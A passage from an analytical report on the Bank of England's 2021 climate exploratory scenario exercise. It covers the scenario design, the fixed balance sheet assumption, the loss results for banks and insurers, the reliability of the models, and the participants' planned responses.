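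Only the first aim resembles that of an ordinary capital test. The third concerns the effect of taking part, so the exercise could achieve it even if every loss estimate were wrong. The Bank expected to learn too, since it thought expertise in modelling these risks was "in its infancy" everywhere. In the Bank of England's (2021) launch announcement, its governor, Andrew Bailey, said firms would have to look further ahead than usual and build their own ability to analyse scenarios.

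Eighteen institutions took part. Seven were banks and building societies: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. They provided around 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. Five life insurers (Aviva, Legal & General, M&G, Phoenix and Scottish Widows) held about 65% of their market's assets. Six general insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, collected about 60% of UK premiums. Aviva belonged to both insurance groups. The last participant was the Lloyd's insurance market. Ten of its syndicates did the detailed work, and Lloyd's used their results to estimate losses for the whole market.

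In 2021 the Bank put banks and insurers through the same scenarios for the first time. It tested them together because each can cause losses for the other. If an insurer stops covering a house against floods, the house loses value and the bank's mortgage on it becomes riskier. If a bank stops lending to a company, an insurer that owns the company's bonds may lose money.

### Three scenarios, each 30 years long

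The Bank chose a 30-year horizon because climate change and climate policy both take decades to cause losses. Each scenario ran from 2021 to 2050.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGFS scenario it started from | Net Zero 2050 | Delayed Transition | Current Policies |
| New climate policy | From 2021, tightening gradually | From 2031, suddenly | None |
| UK and EU carbon price per tonne, in 2010 dollars | Rises from $30 to just under $900 by 2050 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then rises to over $1,000 by 2050 | Does not rise |
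| Warming in year 10 | 1.4°C | 1.4°C | 2.5°C |
| Warming in year 30 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| UK GDP in year 30, compared with a path without climate risks | 1.4% lower | 4.6% lower | 7.8% lower |

The Early Action scenario does little harm to the economy as a whole but harms some industries. Electricity supply falls as much as 44% below its normal path, then recovers almost completely by 2050 as companies replace their fossil-fuel plants.

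The Late Action scenario includes something close to an ordinary stress test, which begins ten years into the scenario. UK unemployment peaks at 8.5%, the same level as in the Bank's 2025 capital test, and house prices fall by 19%. Cement production drops as much as 82% below its normal path. The Bank did not specify what makes governments act, but suggested that a run of climate disasters might.

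The Bank gave the Early Action and Late Action scenarios the same temperatures, although it accepted that early action has a better chance of limiting warming. Any difference between a participant's losses in the two scenarios therefore came only from the timing of policy, but the design also left out one of the main benefits of acting early.

In the No Additional Action scenario, the UK economy keeps growing without a crash, at about 1.2% a year towards the end, and unemployment and inflation hardly change. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 7.8% loss of output would reduce annual growth by less than 0.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the economy's normal ups and downs. Losses also reach much larger industries than in the other two scenarios. Real estate, which makes up 14% of the UK economy, ends 11% below its normal path.

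### Bringing later warming forward

Under No Additional Action, the worst physical effects of warming would arrive after 2050, when the scenario stops. Extending the scenario to reach them would have required participants to project losses over 60 years, so the Bank kept it at 30 years and changed the scenario's climate in three ways.

First, the exercise used a scenario whose economic calendar runs to 2050, but gave it the weather that might occur between 2050 and 2080 if governments took no further climate action.

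Second, the Bank chose an unusually hot version of that climate. It used the 90th percentile of projected warming under unchanged policies, meaning that nine out of ten projected outcomes were cooler. Warming on this path would reach 4.1°C by the end of the century.

Third, the scenario started with a jump in warming and sea levels. Warming was about 1.1°C when the exercise began, and participants had to assume that it rose to 2.3°C on the first day.

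The scenario was much more severe than one that showed warming in the years when it was expected. The Bank considered 2.3°C plausible for the middle of the century under unchanged policies, so a scenario with the expected timing might have ended at about the temperature where this one began. Participants would then have reported small physical losses, which would have given little indication of the danger later on.

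The choice of a hot path also addressed a criticism of the original proposal. In March 2020, researchers from the London School of Economics, Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh responded to the Bank's consultation in the Grantham Research Institute's *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change* (2020). They welcomed the 30-year horizon but objected that the proposed scenarios used central estimates. They argued that an exercise without unlikely and severe outcomes was not strictly a stress test and might hide weaknesses. The Bank said it used the 90th percentile because of uncertainty about temperatures and physical damage, including effects it could not model, such as conflict and mass migration.

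That reason is only partly convincing. Making the scenario hotter adds loan losses from more floods and poorer harvests, but not from a war or a border crisis. Participants could have done well in the hotter scenario without learning anything about how they would fare in those events.

The method was unrealistic in other ways. No bank will face the weather of 2080 with the borrowers it had in 2020. By then, towns would have had decades to build sea walls and companies to move their factories. The Bank assumed that existing UK flood defences would be maintained but not upgraded, so the protection they gave fell by half in year 10 and by two-thirds in year 30. The scenario also sometimes combines the policies of one year with the weather of another. Flood Re, a scheme that keeps insurance affordable for homes at high risk of flooding, closes in 2039 in the scenario, as the law provides, but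 the weather that year is roughly the weather of 2069.

The jump also removed the slow build-up, which is a serious limitation in a test of a gradual risk. A participant could learn how badly a much hotter world would hurt its present business, but not when during the warming it would have noticed the danger and acted.

The temperatures in Early and Late Action are medians, so when No Additional Action produces larger losses, part of the gap comes from comparing an unusually bad outcome of one policy with a middling outcome of the others. The Bank called No Additional Action "deliberately severe" when it published the results, but a reader who saw only a chart of the three loss totals could easily miss this.

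### A balance sheet that stays in 2020

Participants applied all three scenarios to the assets and liabilities they had at the end of 2020. The Bank fixed the balance sheet partly to measure the exposure of existing businesses, and partly because nobody can confidently predict what a bank will own in 2045.

The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) explains that, in the exercise, loans never mature and borrowers never pay them down. A loan with five years left at the start still has five years left in 2050. When a borrower defaults, the loan stays on the books and the bank does not replace it. The balance sheet does not grow with inflation or the economy. Every five years the bank reports its total provisions, the sums it has set aside for loans it does not expect to recover in full. European bank stress tests use a similar rule, but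 they cover only a few years, so the assumption has less time to become unrealistic.

A hypothetical bank has lent £100 million to companies that run coal-fired power stations, and the loans have five years left at the end of 2020. In the Late Action scenario, the jump in carbon prices in 2031 would cost the bank 60% of whatever it was still lending them.

| What the bank does when the loans fall due | Coal lending in 2031 | Loss |
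|---|---|---|
| Renews all of them (the fixed balance sheet) | £100m | £60m |
| Renews half | £50m | £30m |
| Renews none | £0 | £0 |

The CBES measured the loss in the first row. Any bank with the same loans would report about £60 million, however confident its managers were of getting out of them in time. If the Bank had let participants include their own plans in the figures, a cautious bank might have reported £60 million and an optimistic one nothing, and the difference would have reflected their plans rather than their lending. Results can also be compared across scenarios. If the same loans lost £25 million in Early Action, the £35 million difference would be due entirely to the later and more sudden policy.

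However, £60 million is probably too high as a forecast. The loans fall due in 2025, six years before the shock, and again in 2030 if the bank renews them for five years. Most managers would lend less on at least one of those dates. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) acknowledges that the assumption probably raised projected losses overall.

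A fixed balance sheet can also push projected losses down. Suppose a bank has £100 million of personal loans, a tenth of the remaining good loans default every five years, and the bank recovers nothing. With a fixed balance sheet, it loses £10 million in the first five years, £9 million in the next five and less in each later period, for a total of about £47 million over 30 years. If it replaced every bad loan with a similar new one, it would lose £60 million. The real effect is stronger because the riskiest borrowers tend to default first, leaving a safer group behind. The Bank of England noticed this most in consumer credit, where defaults are common even in normal times.

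Insurers followed a different version of the rule, called an instantaneous shock. For each reporting date, they applied that year's scenario conditions, including the carbon price, the weather and the state of the economy, to their assets and liabilities at the end of 2020, as if those conditions had occurred immediately. Life insurers recalculated the value of their shares and bonds, assuming that current prices take little or no account of climate risk. General insurers recalculated their claims but could not raise premiums or buy more reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

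This assumption suited general insurers badly. If an insurer collects £100 million in premiums and its yearly claims rise from £80 million to £120 million, the shock produces a £20 million shortfall. But most of its policies last a year, so it could raise prices at renewal and pass much of the cost on to customers. The Bank of England later called the assumption less appropriate for firms that write contracts of one or two years.

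The fixed balance sheet is a deeper problem for tests of AI dependence. Warming comes from outside a bank, so a climate exercise can reasonably hold the bank constant and measure the effect of warming on it. But dependence on AI grows inside an institution as it retrains or loses staff and retires older systems, so an exercise that kept the institution as it is today would also keep the risk at today's level.

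### Company by company

The Bank required each bank and life insurer to study at least its 100 largest corporate counterparties individually, rather than only multiply loans by an industry average. Counterparties were companies whose loans, bonds or shares the participant held, and the requirement applied where the exposure was more than £10 million. Participants had to consider how the scenario would affect each company's income, costs and operations, such as whether a flood could close its factories or a new policy could make its equipment worthless. The Bank encouraged participants to question the companies directly.

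The Bank supplied paths for the output of 59 UK industries, but an industry average can be wrong for an individual company. For example, the path for electricity supply recovers because wind and solar gradually replace fossil fuels. A participating bank that applied this path to a company with only coal plants would predict a recovery that might never happen. Participants could still use the industry paths for their smaller customers.

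A company's plans to adapt counted only if it had publicly committed to them, was already carrying them out and was highly likely to finish. The key technology also had to be in use by the end of 2020. An oil company that had only promised to move into wind power therefore received no credit. This test made losses harder to understate, but it added to the upward bias that the fixed balance sheet gave the loss estimates, because over 30 years many companies will adapt in ways they have not yet begun.

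The Bank let participants choose their own models and expected less checking of those models than in its capital test. That freedom helped with the aim of building skills but made the first aim harder to meet, since two banks could report different losses on the same company for reasons unrelated to the company.

### The questionnaire and planned responses

Participants also answered a long questionnaire in six parts. It covered explanations of their results, what they would do in each scenario, their views on climate risks (including lawsuits), how they currently managed those risks, how they planned to improve, and their methods for each product. The Bank also asked for the papers that had gone to their boards and a summary of what senior managers had challenged and changed. These documents let supervisors see whether directors had engaged with the exercise or left it to a modelling team.

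The Bank seems to have scaled back one of its earlier ideas. According to the Grantham Research Institute, the 2019 proposal would have required each participant to submit the "temperature alignment" of its balance sheet, a measure of how much warming its investments are consistent with. The final questionnaire covered participants' progress towards estimating such measures.

The Bank separated the loss estimates from management actions, which are the steps institutions say they would take in response to the scenario. Participants chose actions such as lending less to an industry or charging it more from a menu, and gave the date of each action and its effect on their losses. For the most important actions, they also had to describe anything the action depended on.

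The exercise had different rules on foresight for estimating losses and for planning responses. When a bank estimated its losses, it could use the scenario's later years where they mattered to a loan's remaining life, but it could not anticipate the sudden policy change in the Late Action scenario. When it planned its responses, it had to act as if it were living through the scenario without knowing what came next. The second rule is more realistic, but it is hard to follow when staff can already see the next 30 years of the scenario.

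### Why the Bank asked twice

Plans that make sense for one institution may not work when every institution adopts them. Suppose three banks have each lent £50 million to the same airline, and each decides to stop lending, assuming that the airline will borrow from someone else. If all three stop together, the airline may go bankrupt and the banks may lose much of their £150 million. A supervisor who only added up the three plans would miss this possible loss and record a large reduction in risk.

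Participants' plans depend on what they assume about their competitors, the size of their losses and government help. If their assumptions conflict, their plans cannot all work. The Bank of England gave this as a main reason for a second round. A second round lets a supervisor change the assumptions and see which plans still work. It also lets the supervisor fill gaps in the first set of answers.

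The second round began on February 9, 2022. According to the Bank of England (2022), every participant from the first round took part, and none had to update its loss estimates. They had until March 31 to answer a few questions. The round dealt mainly with the second of the three aims, which concerned business models and responses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Bank of England launches a second round of the Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022).

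The Bank asked participants to do five things:

- describe in more detail the business opportunities they would pursue, without assuming that they would get there before their competitors;
- assume that competitors were taking similar actions, and explain how that would change their own;
- assume that their losses were twice their central estimate, and explain what they would do differently;
- explain how they judged whether a company's plan to reach net zero was credible;
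- say whether households at risk from climate change would still need public support to get financial services, and what kind.

The second request directly addresses the airline problem, and the first addresses the reverse, in which every bank expects to profit from the same wind farms. The third is an easy way to deal with doubtful models. If a bank's plan works only when its loss estimate is right, doubling the estimate will reveal that without anyone having to build a better model first.

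In this round, participants reconsidered their plans in words, but the Bank did not feed those plans back into the scenarios. In No Additional Action, for example, the path of the economy does not explicitly account for banks and insurers withdrawing from flood-prone areas, although their withdrawal would itself lower house prices and spending there. The exercise could therefore reveal a conflict between plans, but not how much damage that conflict would do.

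### Risks and figures outside the exercise

For banks, the exercise covered the risk that borrowers would not repay. The Bank excluded trading losses because banks constantly buy and sell their trading assets, so a snapshot from 2020 would have had little meaning in a scenario that ran to 2050. It also wanted banks to concentrate on studying their borrowers. The exclusion is reasonable for a fixed balance sheet, but it left out one of the fastest ways a change in climate policy could hurt a bank. In the Late Action scenario, share prices fall by close to 20% in the UK and the United States.

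The exercise also excluded other market risks, banks' pension schemes, structured finance (such as bundles of loans resold to investors) and fully government-guaranteed loans from pandemic schemes. Life insurers did not estimate what would happen if climate change altered how long their customers lived.

More fundamentally, the Bank did not try to project the full effect on banks' earnings or capital positions, although banks gave rough figures for risk-weighted assets. Without that projection, nobody could calculate the low point of each bank's capital ratio, so a supervisor would have had nothing to compare with a hurdle.

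The Bank said in advance that it would publish results for the system, and perhaps ranges across participants, but not results for any named firm.

### The Bank's own list of differences

In the same year, the Bank of England ran its usual capital test, which it calls a solvency stress test. When it launched the CBES, the Bank listed seven features that set the new exercise apart.

| Feature | Solvency stress test | CBES |
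|---|---|---|
| Scope | Economic and financial variables | Climate variables as well |
| Participants | Banks and building societies | Banks and insurers, with the same scenarios |
| Scenarios | A much shorter horizon | Three scenarios of 30 years each |
| Purpose | Judging whether banks have enough capital | Exploring a risk and building skills |
| Models | Established methods, with stricter checks | New methods, with detail by place, industry and company |
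| Capital requirements | Results inform them | Results do not inform them |
| Rounds | One | A second round expected |

The Bank described the CBES as an exploratory exercise "as opposed to a stress test". The two differ more in how the Bank uses the results than in their basic method.

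## What the 2021 exercise found

Participants in the CBES expected climate change to cost them money in all three scenarios, but not enough to threaten their survival. The Bank of England estimated that it would reduce annual profits by roughly 10% to 15% on average. In *Climate capital*, Sam Woods (2022), the deputy governor for prudential regulation, said that such losses would not by themselves make him question the stability of the system. They would, however, leave it weaker when another shock arrived.

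In the Late Action scenario, about 40% of banks' extra losses fell in the first five years after governments acted, so an annual average understates the losses in those years. At 12.5% a year, the bank that earns £1 billion would lose £125 million a year, or £3.75 billion over 30 years. If 40% of that fell in the first five years, the bank would lose £300 million a year, or £1.5 billion over those five years, during a recession that would already have cut its income. It would probably still survive, but the Bank of England had not asked for full projections of income and capital, so nobody could check this for each bank.

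### Losses by scenario

Estates Gazette's *Lenders and insurers face £340bn hit from unchecked climate risk* gives the combined losses of banks and insurers, and Wass (2022), reporting for S&P Global, gives the banks' share. Subtracting the banks' share from the total gives an approximate figure for insurers.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' extra loan losses | £85bn | £110bn | £60bn |
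| Insurers' extra losses | About £125bn | About £180bn | About £275bn |
| Combined | £209bn | £289bn | £334bn |
| Fall in the value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

All of these losses are in addition to what participants would have lost in a hypothetical economy without climate risk. Banks lost most in Late Action and least in No Additional Action, while insurers lost most in No Additional Action. Combined losses are highest in No Additional Action only because insurers' losses rise by more than banks' losses fall in that scenario.

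The combined figure also adds up different kinds of loss. *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)*, a set of Bank slides by Adeleye, Claus and Monclin-Evans, gives the banks' part as 30 years of losses on loans. The life insurers' part is the fall in the value of their investments at the end of the scenario. For general insurers, the Bank added the fall in investments at that date to 30 years of extra claims. The total gives a rough sense of scale, but nobody would have to pay that amount.

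Banks lose money on loans over any 30-year period, even without climate change. *Stress tests show climate delay could cost banks an extra £110bn* (2022), a response to the results by the campaign group Positive Money, puts the banks' total losses in Late Action at around £225 billion. Climate risk therefore roughly doubled their normal losses in that scenario and raised them by just over half in No Additional Action.

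In the Early Action and Late Action scenarios, the worst corporate losses were in mining (including oil and gas extraction), manufacturing, transport, and wholesale and retail trade. Banks expected losses equal to 35% of their lending to these industries, more than twice the rate for companies in general. The industries most exposed to the transition made up about 14% of banks' corporate lending but accounted for a third of the money banks set aside for bad corporate loans.

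Owners of homes that could not be made energy efficient enough did even worse. In both scenarios, homes had to meet a minimum efficiency standard from 2035, and banks assumed that nobody would buy a house that could not be improved enough to meet it. In Early Action, they projected losses of 35.8% on mortgages for houses stuck in the two lowest efficiency bands. These mortgages made up less than 1% of mortgage lending, so the effect on the banks was small.

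In the No Additional Action scenario, flooding caused most of the mortgage losses, and nearly half of the losses came from a tenth of postcode districts. General insurers expected their average annual losses to rise by about 50% in the UK, mainly because of floods, and by about 70% in the United States, mainly because of tropical cyclones. In the worst-hit 5% of UK postcodes, the expected increase was 548%.

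The Bank also gave general insurers seven hypothetical lawsuits, separate from the three scenarios. In one, a company had misled its customers about how green it was, and in another, the claimants sued lenders for financing polluters. The insurers thought policies protecting company directors were the most likely to pay out. Such a policy for a large global company typically covers more than £100 million, shared among insurers that each take on between £2 million and £7.5 million. The participants had written about 8,500 of these policies. Many insurers were adding up their exposure to climate lawsuits across products for the first time, and several struggled to find the information.

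### Who bears the losses

Life insurers' investments lost about £200 billion in the No Additional Action scenario, but shareholders bore only about a tenth of that loss. Depending on the product, the rest was either passed on to customers or offset by the way insurers value their liabilities to policyholders.

- In a unit-linked fund, a common form of pension saving, the customer owns the ups and downs of the investments. If the fund falls by 15%, so do the customer's savings.
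- In a with-profits fund, customers share the loss among themselves, with some support from shareholders.
- An annuity pays a customer a fixed income for life, and the insurer buys bonds to match those payments. If a bond's market price falls but the company that issued it keeps paying, the insurer still receives its money. A rule called the matching adjustment lets the insurer lower the calculated value of its promises to customers, which offsets much of the fall in the bond's price.

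General insurers planned to cover higher claims by raising premiums. Stefan Claus (2022), who worked on insurance at the Bank, said in *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, a speech to the insurance industry, that No Additional Action would reduce insurers' profits by around £1.2 billion a year. That comes to £36 billion over 30 years, a small part of the roughly £275 billion in the table. Claus said that policyholders might be more exposed to climate risk than insurers.

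Bank of England staff estimated that the energy improvements required in the Early and Late Action scenarios would cost the participating banks' UK mortgage customers about £75 billion. A bank recorded a loss from these costs only if they pushed a borrower into default.

The Bank's conclusion that firms could absorb the costs that fell on them was therefore a claim about their solvency. An institution can stay solvent by shifting a loss onto people less able to bear it, and it would still pass a test that measured only capital.

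### How far to trust the estimates

Around a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate exposures were to companies that also borrowed from another participant. The Bank could therefore compare what different lenders expected to lose on the same company in the same scenario. On average, the highest estimate was about ten times the lowest.

Bank staff calculated how much this disagreement could change the totals. If every lender had used the lowest loss rate that any bank gave for each shared company, losses on those companies in Early Action would have been 0.21 times the submitted amount. With the highest rate, they would have been 2.31 times that amount.

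Part of the gap is legitimate, because one bank's loan may be safer than another bank's loan to the same company. But banks also disagreed about whether companies would carry out their plans to cut emissions, and they could not all be right about that. Across whole corporate loan books, the highest loss rates were only about twice the lowest. Some of the errors probably cancelled out, since a bank that is too gloomy about one customer may be too hopeful about the next. That makes the system-wide totals somewhat more credible, but it does little to help a bank decide whether to lend to a particular company.

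Closer agreement among the banks' results would not have proved much either. Few banks had built their own climate models, and many bought them from the same small group of outside firms. Anil Kashyap, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in a 2022 speech, *It's the risk management, stupid!*, that every participant had used outside consultants for some of the modelling. If five banks use the same model, its errors appear in all five results, and a supervisor may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

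Some of these models were crude. Kashyap described one that calculated a company's costs by multiplying its emissions by the carbon price. This method assigns large costs to a steelmaker but almost none to a finance company that lends to steelmakers and would suffer if they failed. Other models assumed that companies would keep their market share, which amounts to assuming that they adapt successfully.

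Many insurers also ignored the effect of companies' debts on their share prices. Suppose a business is worth £100 million and owes £60 million, so its shares are worth £40 million. If the business loses 20% of its value, it still owes £60 million, so its shares fall by half to £20 million. A model that applied the 20% fall directly to the shares would understate the loss by more than half.

Kashyap was most struck by how much missing data hampered the participants. Lenders seldom knew how energy-efficient their customers' houses were or where a company's suppliers had their factories. He was also surprised by how much the quality of modelling varied within a single firm. One bank had examined flood risk property by property and allowed for the end of the Flood Re insurance scheme in 2039, but had done nothing on heat, coastal erosion or windstorms.

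A large proportion of general insurers could not make their models match the physical conditions the Bank had specified. Those that adjusted their models typically reported much higher losses. This is probably the best clue to the direction of the errors, because it suggests that weak modelling understated losses.

In their own checks, the Bank's staff also found that life insurers' investment losses in the Late Action and No Additional Action scenarios could be around 50% higher than submitted. Correcting for some of the gaps in banks' modelling could raise corporate loan losses in No Additional Action by 40%.

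The largest revision concerned UK general insurers, whose annual losses could rise by up to four times as much as the insurers had projected. For every £100 million of annual losses at the start, the insurers expected a rise to £150 million, and a rise four times as large would take losses to £300 million. This is consistent with Claus's description of the same analysis as up to a doubling of insurers' estimates, because he compared the final levels rather than the increases. Staff chose cautious assumptions to see how sensitive the results were, so the fourfold figure is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

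These corrections concern how well participants followed the scenarios. The revised totals are still not good forecasts, because the fixed balance sheet probably pushed losses up and the exclusions pushed them down. Woods considered banks' trading losses the most notable exclusion.

### The claim that early action costs least

A key finding of the Bank of England (2022) was that overall costs would be lowest if governments acted early and managed the transition well. This finding compares early action with both late action and no action, and the evidence for each comparison is different.

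Every type of participant lost less in Early Action than in Late Action. That was close to inevitable, because the Bank had written a recession into Late Action, and a participating bank whose model showed smaller losses there would have assumed the model was wrong. UK output in Late Action is about 8% below its normal path in 2033, and around 1.5 million jobs disappear. The Bank assumed that other industries could not quickly take on those workers. In Early Action, greater energy efficiency and other effects of climate policy offset most of the cost of higher carbon prices.

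The scenarios also combined delay with surprise. Both had to reach net zero by 2050, so starting ten years later left less time and made the change more abrupt. Nobody tested an early but sudden policy, in which governments raised carbon prices sharply in 2021 and caused the recession then. The results therefore do not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of acting without warning. Both scenarios assumed the same warming, however, which understates the case for acting early.

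Participants estimated how much more delay would cost and where the losses would fall. Banks' climate losses were 30% higher in Late Action, a fairly small difference given that the loss of UK output in 2050 was more than three times as large. Their losses on companies, such as coal and cement producers, were similar in the two scenarios, although in Late Action they came over a shorter period. Most of the difference came from mortgages, because homeowners lost their jobs while house prices were falling.

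The 30% is also more reliable than either of the totals it is calculated from, because a bank that underestimates its losses by half in both scenarios still gets the ratio between them right. Banks disagreed over shared customers to almost the same extent in Late Action, where the totals could have been 0.22 to 2.27 times what banks submitted, so the main errors may well have been common to both scenarios.

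Banks reported losses of about £60 billion in the No Additional Action scenario, £25 billion less than in Early Action. Taken at face value, this means that a bank interested only in its loans up to 2050 would be better off if governments took no additional action.

Woods called the comparison misleading because the scenarios end in such different conditions. By 2050 the danger has largely passed in Early and Late Action, but it is still growing in No Additional Action. The Bank of England calculated that if the trends at the end of that scenario continued, the loss of UK output would double to 16% over the next 30 years, and it expected many of the effects to speed up. The banks' figures stop in 2050, so they leave out these later losses.

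Woods was right that a 30-year total leaves out most of the harm from unchecked warming. But his argument relies on climate science and how the Bank wrote the scenario. The banks' results could not support it because the banks did not estimate losses after 2050. If the Bank had not brought later warming forward, the estimated losses from doing nothing would presumably have been even lower.

The ranking of the scenarios by losses also depends on whose estimates one uses. When Bank staff corrected for gaps in the modelling of companies, banks' losses in No Additional Action rose to about the same level as in Late Action. Early Action then has the lowest losses for banks as well, but only because of this correction.

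Insurers' results show more of the long-term damage because share prices depend on expected profits. An investor in 2050 would pay less for a company that faced decades of worsening floods, so the price would reflect some of the harm after 2050. But much of this result came from the Bank, which told participants that by the end of the No Additional Action scenario, share prices would be just under 20% lower in the UK and 25% lower in the United States than they would otherwise have been. The insurers calculated how these and other changes would affect their own investments.

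The comparison date also affects the results for insurers. Their investment losses were at first highest in Early Action, because climate policy reduced companies' profits sooner and the Bank assumed that markets would not anticipate the later policy. An insurer that compared the scenarios after five years would have concluded that early action cost the most. Any exercise on a slowly growing risk can mislead in this way if it ends too early, because it will include the cost of prevention but leave out most of the harm prevented.

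### How participants planned to respond

Most participants gave much the same answer when asked what they would do in each of three very different futures. They drew on climate plans they had already published. All 18 were aiming for net-zero emissions from the activities they financed, one by 2040 and the others by 2050.

Banks planned their largest cuts in lending to mining, oil and gas extraction, and oil refining, which together made up a small share of their corporate loans. Insurers planned smaller cuts in similar industries. They preferred to press companies to change, and to let bonds mature instead of selling them early. In the Early Action and Late Action scenarios, banks also expected to lend more to renewable energy firms, battery developers and builders, and to offer cheaper mortgages on energy-efficient homes.

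These plans suit a world in which carbon becomes expensive, but they are poorly suited to the No Additional Action scenario, where the carbon price never rises and the main threats to borrowers are floods, storms and heat. A bank that stopped lending to oil companies would still be exposed to losses on its mortgages in flood plains.

The Bank said participants had found it hard to think about their responses in depth, partly because they did not know what form climate policy would take. This uncertainty explains why answers were vague better than why they were identical. A firm that has publicly committed to a plan may also be reluctant to tell its supervisor that the plan would be wrong in one of the three scenarios.

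Participants did propose some measures specific to No Additional Action. Banks would lend less against properties at high risk of flooding, and general insurers would raise prices at the yearly renewal. As a result, about 7% of the UK households that the insurers covered might have to go without insurance, because no one would insure their homes or they could not afford the premium. Green Alliance's *Results of Bank of England’s Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022) translates this into two million homes, which is a reasonable guide to the scale but somewhat too high, because it applies the percentage to all households, including those already uninsured.

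A household that loses its insurance may also be unable to get a new mortgage. When its current deal ends, it could have to pay its existing lender's standard variable rate, which is usually more expensive. Insurers' plans to keep customers covered depended partly on the government. They suggested better flood defences and a continuing public scheme to share flood risk, extended to homes built after 2009, which Flood Re excludes.

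Testing banks and insurers together proved useful because it showed where their assumptions conflicted. Following the Bank's guidance, banks had assumed that the share of homes with insurance would fall from 95% to 90%. If insurers dropped 7% of the homes they covered, it would fall to about 88%. The difference is small nationally, but the uninsured homes would be mostly in the places where banks already expected their worst mortgage losses. If insurers had underestimated the flooding, as Bank staff suspected, even more households would lose cover. Most banks had also assumed that insurance would protect their corporate borrowers from part of the physical damage, but insurers planned to charge more for that protection or reduce it.

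### What changed in the second round

In the second round, the Bank told participants to assume that their competitors were taking similar actions, and some found that their plans no longer worked. Once they had to assume that no other lender would step in, banks recognised that they might bankrupt smaller borrowers if they stopped lending to them.

Some banks said their cuts would therefore fall mainly on large companies, which can raise money elsewhere, for example by selling bonds. But life insurers, which are major buyers of corporate bonds, planned to reduce their holdings in many of the same industries, and each group could cut back more easily if the other did not.

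Life insurers tended to think they could all withdraw together without much trouble by waiting for their bonds to mature. Kashyap pointed out that withdrawing together could make companies default before then. For example, a company might have borrowed £300 million through bonds, with £100 million due in each of the next three years, and expect to repay each batch by selling new bonds. If every insurer declines to buy the new ones, the company has to find £100 million in cash in the first year. If it cannot, it defaults, and the £200 million of bonds not yet due also lose value, so the insurers lose money on bonds they had planned to hold safely to maturity.

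Plans to expand can fail for a similar reason. Participants accepted that green lending would be less profitable if they all competed for it. General insurers planned to buy more reinsurance as protection against extreme losses. According to Claus, few had considered that reinsurance would become more expensive in such a world, or that reinsurers would be in greater danger.

In each case a firm assumed that something, such as the supply of credit or the price of reinsurance, would stay fixed even though its competitors' plans would change it. An insurer would make the same mistake if it planned to hire experienced claims assessors from its rivals should its AI fail, because the rivals might need them at the same time.

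Firms can also damage the economy that all their plans depend on. If banks and insurers cut off fossil-fuel producers faster than other companies can build replacements, energy becomes scarce and expensive. Households and businesses, including businesses that have nothing to do with oil, then have less money to repay their loans. Woods compared the possible effect to the high energy prices of 2022.

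Participants said they would act faster if their losses were twice their estimates, but the total amount they planned to withdraw from carbon-intensive industries hardly changed. General insurers would buy more reinsurance, of more kinds, and raise premiums further. Faster action would worsen the conflict between plans because borrowers would have less time to find other lenders. The Bank warned that faster cuts could push some companies into default, adding to the losses that had prompted the cuts.

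The second round produced better answers in places. Banks described more business opportunities than in the first round, and in more detail, which made it clearer that most of these opportunities existed only if governments acted on climate change. Some banks said they would gradually limit their lending to a difficult client instead of ending the relationship at once. The Bank found other banks' answers less coherent. Banks now saw that leaving an industry would be hard if their competitors left too, but few said what they would do about it.

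## What happens when a test has no hurdle and sets no capital

A vague answer in the CBES had few consequences for a participant. The Bank of England had ruled out using the results to set capital requirements, and it published nothing about any named firm. A bank that could not say how it would leave an industry received only private feedback from its supervisor. Whether that was enough depends on why the Bank chose this design and what firms and supervisors did afterwards.

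### Why the Bank kept capital out

The loss estimates were too unreliable to set capital, since the highest estimate for a company was on average ten times the lowest. Suppose two banks have each lent £100 million to the same steelmaker, and one expects to lose £2 million while the other expects to lose £20 million. If the supervisor added each bank's estimate to its capital buffer, the second bank would have to hold ten times as much extra capital for the same customer, possibly because it had done more careful work. Its managers would then have a strong reason to look for a model that predicted smaller losses.

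The exercise also held balance sheets fixed, so it counted losses that banks could partly avoid by changing what they lend. In a later report on climate risk and capital, the Bank of England (2023) said this approach was not well suited to setting capital requirements. To set them, the Bank would need balance sheets that change during the scenario and less variation between firms' models. It would also have to decide whether one severe scenario, the usual basis for a capital test, is enough when climate policy could develop in so many ways.

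The Bank also wanted firms to learn, which was a typical aim of climate exercises. Sarah Breeden, then a Bank of England director, gave a speech called *Driving different decisions today* (2021) while the CBES was under way. She described a survey of 30 such exercises by NGFS members, only four of which were complete. No member planned to use its exercise to set capital requirements, although some were interested in doing so later. Breeden said that firms that do the calculations themselves have to collect data and build skills.

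The Bank of England's last reason, given when it published the CBES results, was that capital rules are not a suitable tool for dealing with the causes of climate change. It argued that governments have more effective tools and that using capital this way could have unintended effects on the safety of firms. Making a bank hold more capital against a loan to a coal plant helps the bank survive losses but does not close the plant, whose owner may borrow from a lender that the Bank does not supervise.

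This is true, but banks still need capital against flood losses, whoever caused the emissions, just as they need it against recessions they didn't cause. The Bank of England accepted this, and said it would keep studying whether capital rules should change to make firms more resilient. So the case for keeping capital out of the CBES rests mainly on the poor quality of the numbers, and would weaken if they improved.

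### The case for consequences

Critics thought the Bank was letting everyone wait. Green Alliance pointed out that the CBES excluded climate-related capital requirements, and said banks would arguably have to change their lending faster than they planned. Some commentators wanted banks to hold extra capital immediately against loans to carbon-intensive energy companies, because they thought these loans were bound to become riskier as the UK moved towards net zero. The Bank declined, saying that the risk of a particular loan would depend on energy policies that governments had not yet settled, and that some loans might become riskier only after the period that capital rules cover.

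The argument for acting sooner on a slow risk is that a supervisor who waits for solid evidence of losses will get it after the best time to act has passed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises individual banks and insurers, accepts that today's actions will determine the size of future climate risks. In its climate adaptation report, the PRA (2025) said that once physical risks appear throughout the economy, it will be too late to reverse many of them by cutting emissions.

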